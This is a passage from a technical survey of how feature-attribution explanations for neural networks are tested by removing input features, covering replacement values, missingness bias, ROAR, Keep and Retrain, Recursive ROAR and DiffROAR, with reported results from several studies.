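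The regional means used here differ from the mean colour of a whole dataset. They form a mosaic of the picture, whereas the dataset mean is a single grey that carries no information about it. Sokol and Flach advise testers to avoid regional means, and they are clearly right if the goal is to remove information. Their measurement is less informative about the other seven colours, because it counts any change in the prediction as successful removal, including a change caused by adding a large pink shape rather than by losing information.

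Solid colours are not interchangeable, even when they lower the score by a similar amount on average, because the drop can come from different regions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) computed LIME attributions for a ResNet-50, using each of eight solid colours in turn as the replacement. They then compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours and found little more agreement than between random attributions.

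### Blur

Blurring a region replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This removes fine detail but keeps the broad distribution of colour, so the test measures how much the network relied on the detail, which suits some questions better than others. A blurred horse has no mane or eyes but is still a brown shape on green, and that may be enough for a network to recognise it. Blurring a copyright tag makes it illegible but leaves a pale smudge in the corner, which may be all that the Fisher vector classifier from the horse example used.

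Jain and colleagues heavily blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell by eye what many of them showed. They count this as leakage, because the supposedly missing region can still influence the prediction. However, blurred regions disturbed the network less than solid colours did. Blurring keeps the picture more natural but removes less of it, and filling a region from its neighbours or with a generative model involves a similar trade-off.

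Switching from mean-colour replacement to blur can also remove a method's lead. Kakati and Puhan compared their attribution method, MambaLIFT, with MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for the same family of networks. With mean-colour replacement, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against 3.88 on the smaller network and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger. They then repeated the test on the same heatmaps with blur. On the smaller network, the lead fell from 0.28 to between 0.003 and 0.118 (95% confidence interval), and on the larger network the interval included zero.

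Part of this is expected, because a weaker form of removal should bring all the methods closer together. But MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients with noise references shrank by only about a fifth on the smaller network, from 1.62 to between 1.18 and 1.34, while its lead over MambaLRP shrank by more than half. Tuning may explain some of the difference. Kakati and Puhan tuned both methods on a separate set of images, using their scores with mean-colour replacement, and MambaLIFT had more settings to tune. They conclude that MambaLIFT's advantage depends on the replacement.

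### Replacement values that look like evidence

A replacement value is supposed to carry no information about the class. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) show with a satellite image how this can fail. A network scored the label "agricultural land" at 0.90, and the score rose to 0.99 when they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle. In a removal test, that rise would count as evidence that the farmland didn't matter. They add that zero makes little sense as a replacement value for some satellite sensors, since a thermal image never contains a true zero and near-infrared bands always record some radiation.

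Jain and colleagues found the same kind of failure on a large scale and named it missingness bias, meaning errors that a model makes because of the replaced regions, whatever the remaining regions contain. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. As they removed more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which are understandable answers for a picture covered in black squares. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its predictions were unrelated to the original photograph.

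The order of removal made less difference than it should have. The ResNet changed its answers quickly even when Jain and colleagues first removed the patches that a rough gradient map ranked least important, so the black squares probably caused most of the early damage. Results were very similar when they filled the patches with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. On this evidence, the mean colour is no more neutral than black for such a network, and very large patches reduce the bias but don't remove it.

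The effect can also differ between classes in the same test. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied classifiers of time series, which are sequences of measurements where each feature is one time point. They used four public datasets, two network designs, five attribution methods and six replacements, including zero, a local average and random noise. For each input, they removed up to half of the time points in both orders and averaged the gap between the two curves. A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the attribution's order was backwards.

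Replacing features with zero or the local average often gave the highest scores, but much of that success came from one class. Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their scores. On the FordA dataset, an attribution method that hides time points and measures the change in output scored 0.205 with zero replacement but about 0 after the penalty. Since they sampled both classes equally, one class must have averaged about 0.41 and the other about 0, so the test worked for only one class.

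They suggest that the classifier has come to associate the replacement value with one of the classes. This is hard to avoid, because a classifier has to assign some class even to a flat line of zeros. If it assigns class 0, then zeroing the time points of a class 0 input pushes the prediction further towards class 0, and no attribution can make the score fall. A test set with more examples of one class will then produce a different result from a balanced one, with the same model and the same attributions.

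The replacement can also change the sign of the result. On the Wafer dataset, Baer and colleagues scored the same hiding method for a ResNet at 0.329 with local averages, 0.138 with zeros and −0.164 with random noise. Someone who had tried only noise would have concluded that the attribution was misleading. The ranking of replacements can also depend on the network. On FordB, noise gave this method a higher score than zeros for one network design and a lower score for the other.

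The order in which regions are removed can affect a removal test's reliability more than the replacement value does. Klotz and colleagues measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, using satellite images with ten spectral bands. A test scores higher if its results stay stable when slight noise leaves the model's prediction unchanged, and change when stronger noise alters the prediction. When the most relevant regions were removed first, reliability was 0.64 for mean replacement, 0.61 for black and 0.58 for uniform random values. When the least relevant regions were removed first, mean replacement scored 0.75.

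Reversing the order therefore gained 0.11, while the best and worst replacements differed by 0.06. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When farmland fills most of a picture, removing the most relevant fields leaves many others, so the score hardly changes. The researchers tried the least-relevant-first order only with the mean, so the replacement may matter more or less in that order. A test can also be reliable but wrong, for example if it always favours scattered pixels.

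### Deleting patches from an image

Convolutional networks such as ResNet need a value for every pixel because they slide small filters across a complete grid. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its layers update each token using information from the others and accept any number of tokens, so the tester can remove a patch by dropping its token. The network then computes its answer from the remaining tokens.

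Jain and colleagues compared a vision transformer treated this way with the ResNet-50 on blacked-out patches. The transformer kept most of its original answers with large parts of the picture missing, and when it changed an answer, the new one was usually related to the old. Its predictions didn't cluster on mazes and crosswords.

The difference also affected tests of attributions. For each network they removed the top regions according to four rankings: LIME's attributions for that network, for a copy trained from different random starting values, and for the other type of network, and a random ranking. On the ResNet all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish an explanation of the network from a random ranking. On the transformer, as one would hope, the network's own attribution changed the predictions most, the copy's came next, and the other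 two had little effect.

Part of the reduction in bias comes from the type of network rather than from token deletion. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer instead of dropping tokens, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. A partial set of tokens differs from the complete sets used in training, and the remaining tokens keep their position codes, which could reveal where the gaps are. But when the researchers trained another transformer with half of the patches missing, it behaved much like the original, which suggests that the gaps did not seriously disturb the original model.

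In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared deletion with replacement in a single network, so differences between network types could not affect the comparison. Their transformer classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches with attention masking, which stops all other tokens from using information from the chosen patches and so has much the same effect as deleting them. They also tried three fixed replacement values: the darkest value in each scan, and a "black" and a "white" ten standard deviations below and above the average, which is further out than anything in the test scans. The deletion scores below are areas under the curve, so lower is better.

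| Replacement | Random ranking | Best attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (−10) | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White (+10) | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When patches were replaced with extreme black, the test barely distinguished the best attribution from chance. The scores are averaged over three classes, so a network that returned the same probabilities for every altered scan would score one third. All the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, which suggests that the first few black patches had already destroyed most of the prediction.

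Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it separates the methods best and leaves the remaining intensities unchanged. Their figures also support the simpler option of using the darkest value in the scan, which the network has certainly processed before and which recovered most of the difference. Much of the problem with their "black" was that it was so extreme. The study covers one task and a network that was right only 57% of the time, and the two leading attribution methods were too close under every replacement to establish which was better.

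For networks that can't drop patches, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores with a linear function. This was enough to reduce missingness bias in the paper's experiments, so the paper calls the bias superficial, though it allows that some types of model may be harder to correct. If the result holds widely, a network given an image partly covered by black squares still extracts useful information from the visible parts but converts it into inaccurate class scores. However, the test then applies to the corrected network, while the attribution may explain the original one.

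### Removing words

Sokol and Flach point out that a tester can actually remove words from a sentence, because text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths. But there are several ways to remove a word, and they can give different results. For example, if a model rates film reviews, deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The rating may swing from strongly negative to strongly positive, which correctly reflects how the model treats a different review.

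A tester can instead replace the word with a mask token, a special marker used in training models such as BERT to guess a hidden word from its context. The hidden word in "The film was … good" could be "not" or "very", so the rating may land somewhere in the middle. Unlike deletion, which tests the sentence as if the word had never been there, masking measures the effect of not knowing which word it was. A classifier built on such a model is usually trained further on complete sentences, so it may not handle the mask token as well as the model's original training would suggest.

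The tester can also set the word's embedding, its numerical code inside the network, to zero. The word's position remains, but the code there no longer represents any word. This is the closest equivalent of a grey patch in a photograph, and it has the same drawbacks. Training gives the network no reason to treat zeros as neutral. A zero embedding is also the reference input that Sundararajan and colleagues chose for text, so the test may favour Integrated Gradients over methods that use a different reference or none.

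Large language models that write their answers one token at a time generally have no mask token, so testers delete part of the prompt, replace it with neutral filler or mask the model's attention to it. They then measure how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. Tokens are often fragments of words, so deleting them one at a time produces misspellings that the model has rarely seen. Removing whole sentences or documents works better, because a prompt with four documents instead of five is still an ordinary prompt.

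Deleting a passage moves every later token to an earlier position, whereas attention masking leaves positions unchanged. But the mask must block attention to the passage from every later token in every layer. If it blocks attention only from the final token, some of the passage's information will still reach that token through the tokens in between.

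## The case for retraining the model on altered data

Testers try different replacement values to find one that removes a feature without adding anything of its own. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, an early version of their benchmark paper, argue that no value has this property by itself. They require an uninformative value $c$ to occur in the training data and to be independent of the class label $Y$ within the training distribution, written $c \perp Y$.

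A grey patch fails the first condition for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Jain and colleagues, for example, found that a ResNet-50 trained this way misclassified patched pictures as mazes and crossword puzzles.

Now suppose that every photograph in the training set has grey patches, whatever it shows. Grey is then as common in pictures of horses as in pictures of crossword puzzles, so it can't help a network to tell them apart, and training pushes the network to use the remaining pixels instead. If this network is still less accurate than one that learned from intact photographs, the best explanation is that the patches covered information that the remaining pixels lack. (This assumes that the shape of the grey area reveals nothing about the class, which later critics dispute.)

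Retraining also makes the test harder to pass. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often carry the same information, so removing the pixels that an attribution ranks highest can delete one copy and leave another. A conference reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper praised ROAR for dealing with this problem, because the retrained model will use any redundant information that remains.

### How ROAR works

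The test has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the channel mean, which is the dataset's average value for red, green and blue. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so that each attribution method produces five altered copies of the dataset.
3. For each copy, train a new network of the same design from random starting weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
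4. Compare the average with the accuracy that two control rankings give at the same percentage.

One control ranks the pixels at random, and the other ranks them with a Sobel filter, a kind of edge detector. An attribution should beat both, since neither uses the model. Write $\xi_t(g)$ for the accuracy after removing a fraction $t$ of the pixels in the order given by ranking $g$, and $g^R$ for the random ranking. The attribution beats chance if

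$$\xi_t(g) < \xi_t(g^R)$$

A drop in accuracy is informative only when compared with other drops at the same $t$, because nobody knows in advance how far accuracy should fall when the truly most important 30% of pixels are missing.

### An artificial dataset with a known answer

To check the test itself, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features, generated by

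$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

and belongs to class 1 if $z$ is positive. The number $z$ is the signal, and the vector $a$ feeds it into the first four features only. The number $\eta$ is noise that enters all 16 features together, in proportions set by the vector $d$, and $\varepsilon$ adds a little separate noise to each. Four features therefore carry information about the class and twelve carry none. A simple linear model can solve the task.

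Hooker and colleagues compared the correct ranking of the features, a random ranking, and the correct ranking reversed. The reversed ranking is the worst possible because it puts the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly when features were removed in the reversed order, so a tester would have mistaken that ranking for a reasonable attribution. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone, and fell only when informative features were removed.

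A smaller example, with features $x_1 = z/5 + \eta$, $x_2 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, shows why the wrong ranking looked good. $x_3$ alone gives no information about $z$, but a model can use it to cancel the noise by computing $x_1 - x_3 = z/5$, which always has the right sign. If the tester replaces $x_3$ with its average, zero, the model computes $z/5 + \eta$. The noise is usually much larger than the signal, so the model is right only about 56% of the time. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ still determine the class, so a new model trained without $x_3$ can compute $x_1 - x_2 = z/10$ and be right every time.

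Zero is an ordinary value for $x_3$, but the original model's training data contained no examples where $x_3$ was zero and the other two features were large. Even a common replacement value can therefore cause a distribution shift.

The example supports ROAR if the tester wants to know which features carry information about the class. It is less convincing as support for ROAR as a test of faithfulness, because the original model did rely on $x_3$, so an attribution that ranks $x_3$ highly describes that model correctly. The "correct" ranking in the artificial dataset comes from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained model.

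### How to read a fall in accuracy

Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explained. They defend the test by arguing that if accuracy falls, particularly by more than it does under a random ranking, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and the attribution is probably good.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been useless to the model. Hooker and colleagues count a feature as useless if it is informative only in a way that this kind of model can't exploit, such as a U-shaped relationship in a linear model. Neither the original model nor the new one uses such a feature, so an explanation should get no credit under ROAR for ranking it highly. The removed pixels may instead have been redundant. If the remaining features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until the last copy is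 removed, which is one reason to measure it at several percentages of pixels removed.

A fall in accuracy is therefore much easier to interpret than no fall. For the medical report that names a disease twice, an attribution might correctly identify the one mention that the model used, but it would get no credit under ROAR because a new model can learn to use the other mention.

### Ninety per cent of the pixels

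Hooker and colleagues ran their main experiment with ResNet-50 on three collections of photographs: ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images), Birdsnap (47,386 pictures of birds) and Food-101 (75,750 pictures of dishes). They altered every training and test image in all three, far more images than earlier removal tests had used.

The most quoted result comes from replacing pixels at random, without using an attribution method. The network's accuracy was 76.68% on unaltered ImageNet images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels and did not retrain, it fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. New networks trained on images with 90% of their pixels replaced reached 63.53%, with a variation of about 0.13 points over five runs.

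This gap shows that most of the fall without retraining was not caused by lost information. Accuracy dropped by 76 points, and new networks recovered 63 of them from the remaining pixels. At most 13 points can reflect information that was no longer in the images, and perhaps fewer, since a better network might have recovered more. The new networks could not have read the class from the pattern of missing pixels, because the pattern was random. The fall to 0.5% therefore greatly overstates how much the removed pixels mattered.

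The original network may still have used the removed pixels, since the new networks had to learn to classify photographs from scattered dots and may have relied on different evidence. The gap also doesn't establish that tests without retraining put attributions in the wrong order. If unfamiliar inputs lowered accuracy by the same number of points for every ranking, the order would stay the same. That is doubtful, because scattered and clustered removals disturb a network differently, but a single figure for random removal isn't enough to tell.

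Other remedies are possible. Jain and colleagues accept that altered images should resemble the training data, but ask whether retraining is always necessary. Their results with vision transformers suggest that some networks need it much less than a ResNet does.

### Most attributions did worse than chance

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels. They started from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and combined each with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, using 15 noisy copies of every image. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after retraining with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed, where lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

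| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

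The three basic methods did worse than the random ranking and the edge filter, with a small exception. Hooker and colleagues write that the methods did worse at every percentage, but in their figures Guided Backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were removed, by 0.36 points on ImageNet and 1.64 on Birdsnap. This advantage was gone by 30% on every dataset.

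Ordinary SmoothGrad takes 15 times as much computation as the method it averages, and it was often even worse. When it was applied to the plain gradient on Food-101, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left an accuracy of 83.14%, only 1.4 points below the result for intact photographs.

Without retraining, the same basic methods had appeared to work, because accuracy fell quickly for all of them. Hooker and colleagues compare this with the reversed ranking on the artificial dataset, which also looked good until they retrained the model. The comparison is a fair warning that a quick fall in accuracy can mislead, but it doesn't show that these attributions are as wrong as the reversed ranking, because nobody knows the correct ranking for photographs.

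The finding has held up on smaller datasets. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, which estimates each feature's share of the output with a rule from game theory. Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had not tested, did well. Cai and colleagues also obtained worse-than-random results. They think this happened because the test does not remove informative pixels that have negative scores.

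### What squaring changes

On ImageNet, ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared brought accuracy down to 11%. To measure the effect of squaring alone, Hooker and colleagues squared the three basic attributions without averaging. All three improved and slightly beat the random ranking. Guided Backpropagation improved most, by about 8.4 points with 90% of the pixels removed.

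Squaring the scores ranks pixels in the same order as dropping the minus signs. A pixel with a score of −3 moves from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the size of a score may indicate importance better than its sign does. The result also weakens the case against gradients, because Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values from the start. Their method is closer to the squared version than to the signed version, which did worse than a random ranking.

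Squaring alone can't explain accuracies of around 10%. Averaging squared maps over noisy copies has a further effect, which Hooker and colleagues say they can't explain. They observe that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. The two methods worked best when combined with the gradient on ImageNet and Food-101, and with Guided Backpropagation on Birdsnap, where VarGrad lowered accuracy to 5.20%.

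The observation about whole objects worried the conference reviewers, one of whom suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps over fine ones whatever their accuracy and asked Hooker and colleagues to test a method such as Grad-CAM. There is some support for this suspicion, which applies to the random-pixel control as well as the attributions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 61.95% when they removed random pixels and 5.33% when they removed one randomly placed rectangle, so any method that removes solid areas can easily beat the control.

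### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite test, Keep and Retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces all the others with the channel mean. In this test, a better attribution should preserve more of the model's accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues found that this test separated the methods much less. With half of the ImageNet pixels kept, accuracy ranged from about 69% to 73% across methods, compared with about 39% to 72% when the top half was removed. They conclude that pixels sufficient for classification are easier to find than those whose removal reduces accuracy most. This makes sense for photographs, where a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63% accuracy. Almost any selection contains enough information, so a good attribution has little room to stand out.

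But Hooker and colleagues' Keep and Retrain scores for smaller selections differ widely, and they favour different methods from ROAR. With only the top 10% of pixels kept in Birdsnap, accuracy was 37.24% for the random ranking, 55.03% for VarGrad applied to gradients, 62.64% for Integrated Gradients and 65.36% for Integrated Gradients with ordinary SmoothGrad. The methods that failed under ROAR beat the random ranking by a wide margin here, and SmoothGrad, one of the worst under ROAR, came first. On ImageNet, VarGrad applied to gradients scored 53.38%, ten points below the random ranking. Which attributions look good therefore depends on the test, and a narrow spread of scores is a weak reason for setting one of the two tests aside. Cai and colleagues later revived Keep and Retrain and reached a different verdict on Integrated Gradients.

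The two tests together also help explain the squaring result. Removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the bottom tenth of the ranking, and Keep and Retrain at 10% leaves the top tenth. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, retraining on the bottom tenth gave an accuracy of 68.20% and retraining on the top tenth gave 70.38%, compared with about 63.5% for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were therefore more informative than a random sample. This would be expected if large scores of either sign mark useful pixels and scores near zero mark useless ones, because a signed ranking puts the useless pixels in the middle.

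### Where the test does not apply

Hooker and colleagues note that ROAR can fail outright for a decision stump, a model that bases its answer on very few features. Suppose a table has four columns, A, B, C and D, where A and D are identical and the other two are noise. For a stump that reads only A, a perfect attribution gives A all the credit and the other columns zero. The order of the zeros is arbitrary, so a tester might remove the columns in the order A, B, C, D. With A and B gone, a new stump reads D and loses no accuracy. The first two columns in a random ranking are A and D in one case out of six, so average accuracy after two removals is lower, and the random ranking appears to beat the perfect attribution.

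The remedy is to recompute the attribution after each round of retraining. The new stump relies on D, so column D would be removed next. This resembles recursive feature elimination, an older feature-selection technique that trains a model, drops the weakest features and trains again. When the conference committee accepted the paper, it told Hooker and colleagues that they should mention that literature. It also described the reviewers' discussion as extensive and controversial.

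Hooker and colleagues did not recompute attributions in their own experiments because the scale made it impractical. They also consider it unnecessary for deep networks, in which every feature can contribute to the output. But a deep network that can use every pixel need not use all copies of the same information equally. Because they never recomputed the rankings, their experiments can't show that doing so would make no difference.

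### The cost

Combining 18 rankings, five percentages, two tests and three collections of photographs gives 540 altered datasets. Training five networks on each makes 2,700 networks in total. The attributions require further computation. Hooker and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients in 25 steps, so averaging it over 15 noisy copies takes 375 gradient calculations per image, or about 500 million for ImageNet.

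Few researchers have the compute for this, and most later uses are much smaller. Zhang and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 to limit the computation, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same dataset to test a new variant of Integrated Gradients. Removing half of the pixels, in the order that variant ranked them, reduced accuracy to about 30%, well below the results for the other methods compared. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies ROAR to only two of the attribution methods it studies, also to limit computation. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless count ROAR and Keep and Retrain among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because they explicitly control for distribution shift.

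Retraining takes less computation on tabular data, which also allows a simpler form of the test. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses records of people's incomes and credit card defaults. It ranks the columns by their average scores over all the training examples, replaces the top 5% to 50% with their means, and retrains the model. Every row loses the same columns, so the model can't use the pattern of missing values to tell classes apart. But the test no longer checks whether the attribution was right for any particular person.

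The original version has a milder form of the same limitation. It removes different pixels from each image but reports only the accuracy over the whole test set. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* points out that ROAR is about which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to a specific prediction. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, similarly describes retraining tests in its catalogue of evaluation metrics as measuring how informative the selected features are on average. An attribution method could pass such a test and still be wrong about an individual prediction.

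## Whether a retrained model still tests the original explanation

Suppose that a table has two identical columns, A and B, either of which reveals the correct label, and that a model trained on the table reads only A. A correct attribution gives A all the credit. An attribution that credits B is wrong about this model, although B does contain the answer. If the two classes are equally common, removing columns has these effects on accuracy:

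| Removed | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A | 50% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 100% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% |

The original model's accuracy shows which attribution is right. Retraining can't separate them, because a new model learns to read whichever column is left.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the tester wants to know. A hospital deciding which of two blood tests to stop paying for needs to know whether either one is enough on its own, and retraining can show that. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor needs to know which column the deployed model uses, which is what a feature attribution is supposed to identify. *GANMEX* (2020), which reports tests with and without retraining, makes the same distinction. It treats the score from retrained models as an indicator of how well an explanation finds the key features of the dataset, and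 the score without retraining as a measurement of one particular model.

ROAR can even give a better score to an attribution that contains no information about the model. Song and colleagues prove this with a dataset of two independent coin flips in which the label is the first coin. Their attribution ranks one coin or the other first, depending on the model. If a badly trained model relies on the second coin, an attribution that correctly ranks that coin first scores poorly under ROAR, because a retrained model can still predict the label perfectly from the first coin. If a fixed rule instead overwrites every attribution to rank the first coin first, retrained accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible score, although the overwritten attribution is the same for every model. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence that an attribution says more about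 the model. Better scores and more informative attributions could still go together in practice, as they would when a model relies on most of the informative features in its data.

### Looking for sudden drops

Hooker and colleagues measured accuracy with several percentages of the features removed, partly because they expected a sharp drop to show when the last copy of some information had been removed.

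This partly works in the two-column table. Retrained accuracy stays at 100% after one column is removed and falls to 50% after both are, which shows that A and B are redundant. But the curve is the same whichever column is removed first, so it doesn't show which one the original model used.

Adding a column of pure noise, C, causes the same problem with ties as in the decision stump example. Under the correct attribution, B and C tie for second place, so B is removed second only half the time and accuracy after two removals averages 75%. An attribution that splits the credit between A and B always lowers accuracy to 50%, so ROAR ranks it higher even though the model ignores B.

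Sharp drops are also hard to find in photographs. Retrained networks kept most of their accuracy on ImageNet even when Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, the highest percentage they tested. Most of the drop to chance accuracy must therefore happen as the last 10% are removed, a range they did not measure.

If accuracy doesn't drop after retraining, the tester may be unable to tell why. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* applied ROAR to Integrated Gradients and to Kernel SHAP, which estimates each feature's share of the output by hiding different combinations of features. Removing the top-ranked features and retraining did not greatly reduce accuracy. The paper says that both methods may have missed the important features, or that other features in the data may have been able to stand in for most of those removed. Only the first possibility would count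 against the attributions, and the ROAR result can't show which is correct.

For models designed to use few features, Hooker and colleagues suggest a more direct precaution: masking the features the model is known to ignore before retraining. In the two-column table, the tester would blank out B from the start, so removing A would reduce the retrained model's accuracy to chance. This is practical for a linear model that gives most features a weight of exactly zero, because the weights list the ignored features. A deep network has no such list, and people compute attributions largely to find out which features it ignores.

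### Recomputing the attribution after each removal

Another response to redundancy is to recompute the attribution after each round of retraining, which Hooker and colleagues had found impractical at their scale. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) does this for text classifiers and calls the test Recursive ROAR. The test masks the top-ranked 10% of the words, trains a new model on the masked texts, and computes a new attribution for that model to choose the next 10%. It then repeats these steps, keeping the earlier words masked.

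Given the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," a model might rely on "great", which ordinary ROAR would mask first. A retrained model can then use "liked", which the original attribution may have ranked near the bottom, so accuracy stays high. Recursive ROAR recomputes the attributions on the retrained model, finds "liked" and masks it next.

Madsen and colleagues first tried this on the artificial dataset from the ROAR paper. Hooker and colleagues had fixed the removal orders in advance, which avoids the redundancy problem. Madsen and colleagues instead used the weights of a trained linear model as the attribution. Ordinary ROAR then gave a worse curve than the correct order, while Recursive ROAR matched the correct order's curve exactly.

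They then tested four attributions on eight text datasets, with two kinds of network: an LSTM, an older design that reads words in sequence, and RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. To compare results they used the area between two curves:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left[b(r) - p(r)\right] dr}{\int_0^1 \left[b(r) - b(1)\right] dr}$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of words masked, $p(r)$ is the retrained model's performance when the attribution chooses the words, and $b(r)$ is its performance when the words are chosen at random. They compute the areas from measurements at steps of 10%. A score of zero means the attribution does no better than random choice, and 100% means that performance drops immediately to the level for fully masked text.

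The medical records were about 2,200 words long and very repetitive. On the task of detecting diabetes from them, gradients beat random masking for both networks only when the attribution was recomputed.

The best attribution method varied with the task and the network. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9% for the LSTM, clearly worse than random, but 56.7% for RoBERTa, the highest score of the methods tested. It was the worst method for RoBERTa on three synthetic question-answering tasks. Madsen and colleagues doubt that it is usually worth the computation, since it needs 50 gradient calculations per text. Attention weights were among the best attributions for the LSTM on all but one dataset, although many earlier papers had found them unfaithful.

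The size of each step also matters, because removing a tenth of a long record at once can include words that stop mattering once the first few are gone. For RoBERTa on the diabetes task, masking the top 51 or so tokens ranked by Integrated Gradients in one step left performance at 65%. Masking only ten tokens, one at a time and with a new model trained after each, lowered it to 55%.

Recursive ROAR still doesn't establish that the first explanation was right. In the table with columns A, B and C, suppose a method wrongly credits B for the original model's predictions. After B is removed, the retrained model uses A. If the method now correctly credits A, accuracy falls to 50% after two removals. A method that was right both times would produce the same curve. Madsen and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They describe their test as measuring faithfulness for a model architecture, with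 repeated runs to indicate what one can expect for any single model.

### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

ROAR looks only at what is left after the top-ranked features have gone. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wanted to know whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones, which requires looking at both. Their test, DiffROAR, makes two altered copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top-ranked $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and the other keeps only the bottom-ranked $k$ per cent, with zeros everywhere else. They train a new model on each copy and subtract the accuracies:

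$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A positive result means that the ranking puts more useful pixels above less useful ones, and a negative result means that it does the reverse. A random ranking scores zero on average.

At 10%, DiffROAR is the Keep and Retrain accuracy with 10% of the pixels kept, minus the ROAR accuracy with 90% removed. On Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet figures, Integrated Gradients would score about 2 points and VarGrad applied to gradients about 43, although each did worse than random on one of the two tests.

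Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute size of the gradient. For small fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random for most values of $k$ on pictures of clothing. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new model than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to make them misclassify, it was positive on all four datasets. They report broadly similar results without retraining, but these were less consistent across network designs.

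DiffROAR still involves new models, and Shah and colleagues call the lack of a known correct answer a key shortcoming of ROAR. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Trained models were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The models were clearly relying on the digit, yet their gradients highlighted both blocks.

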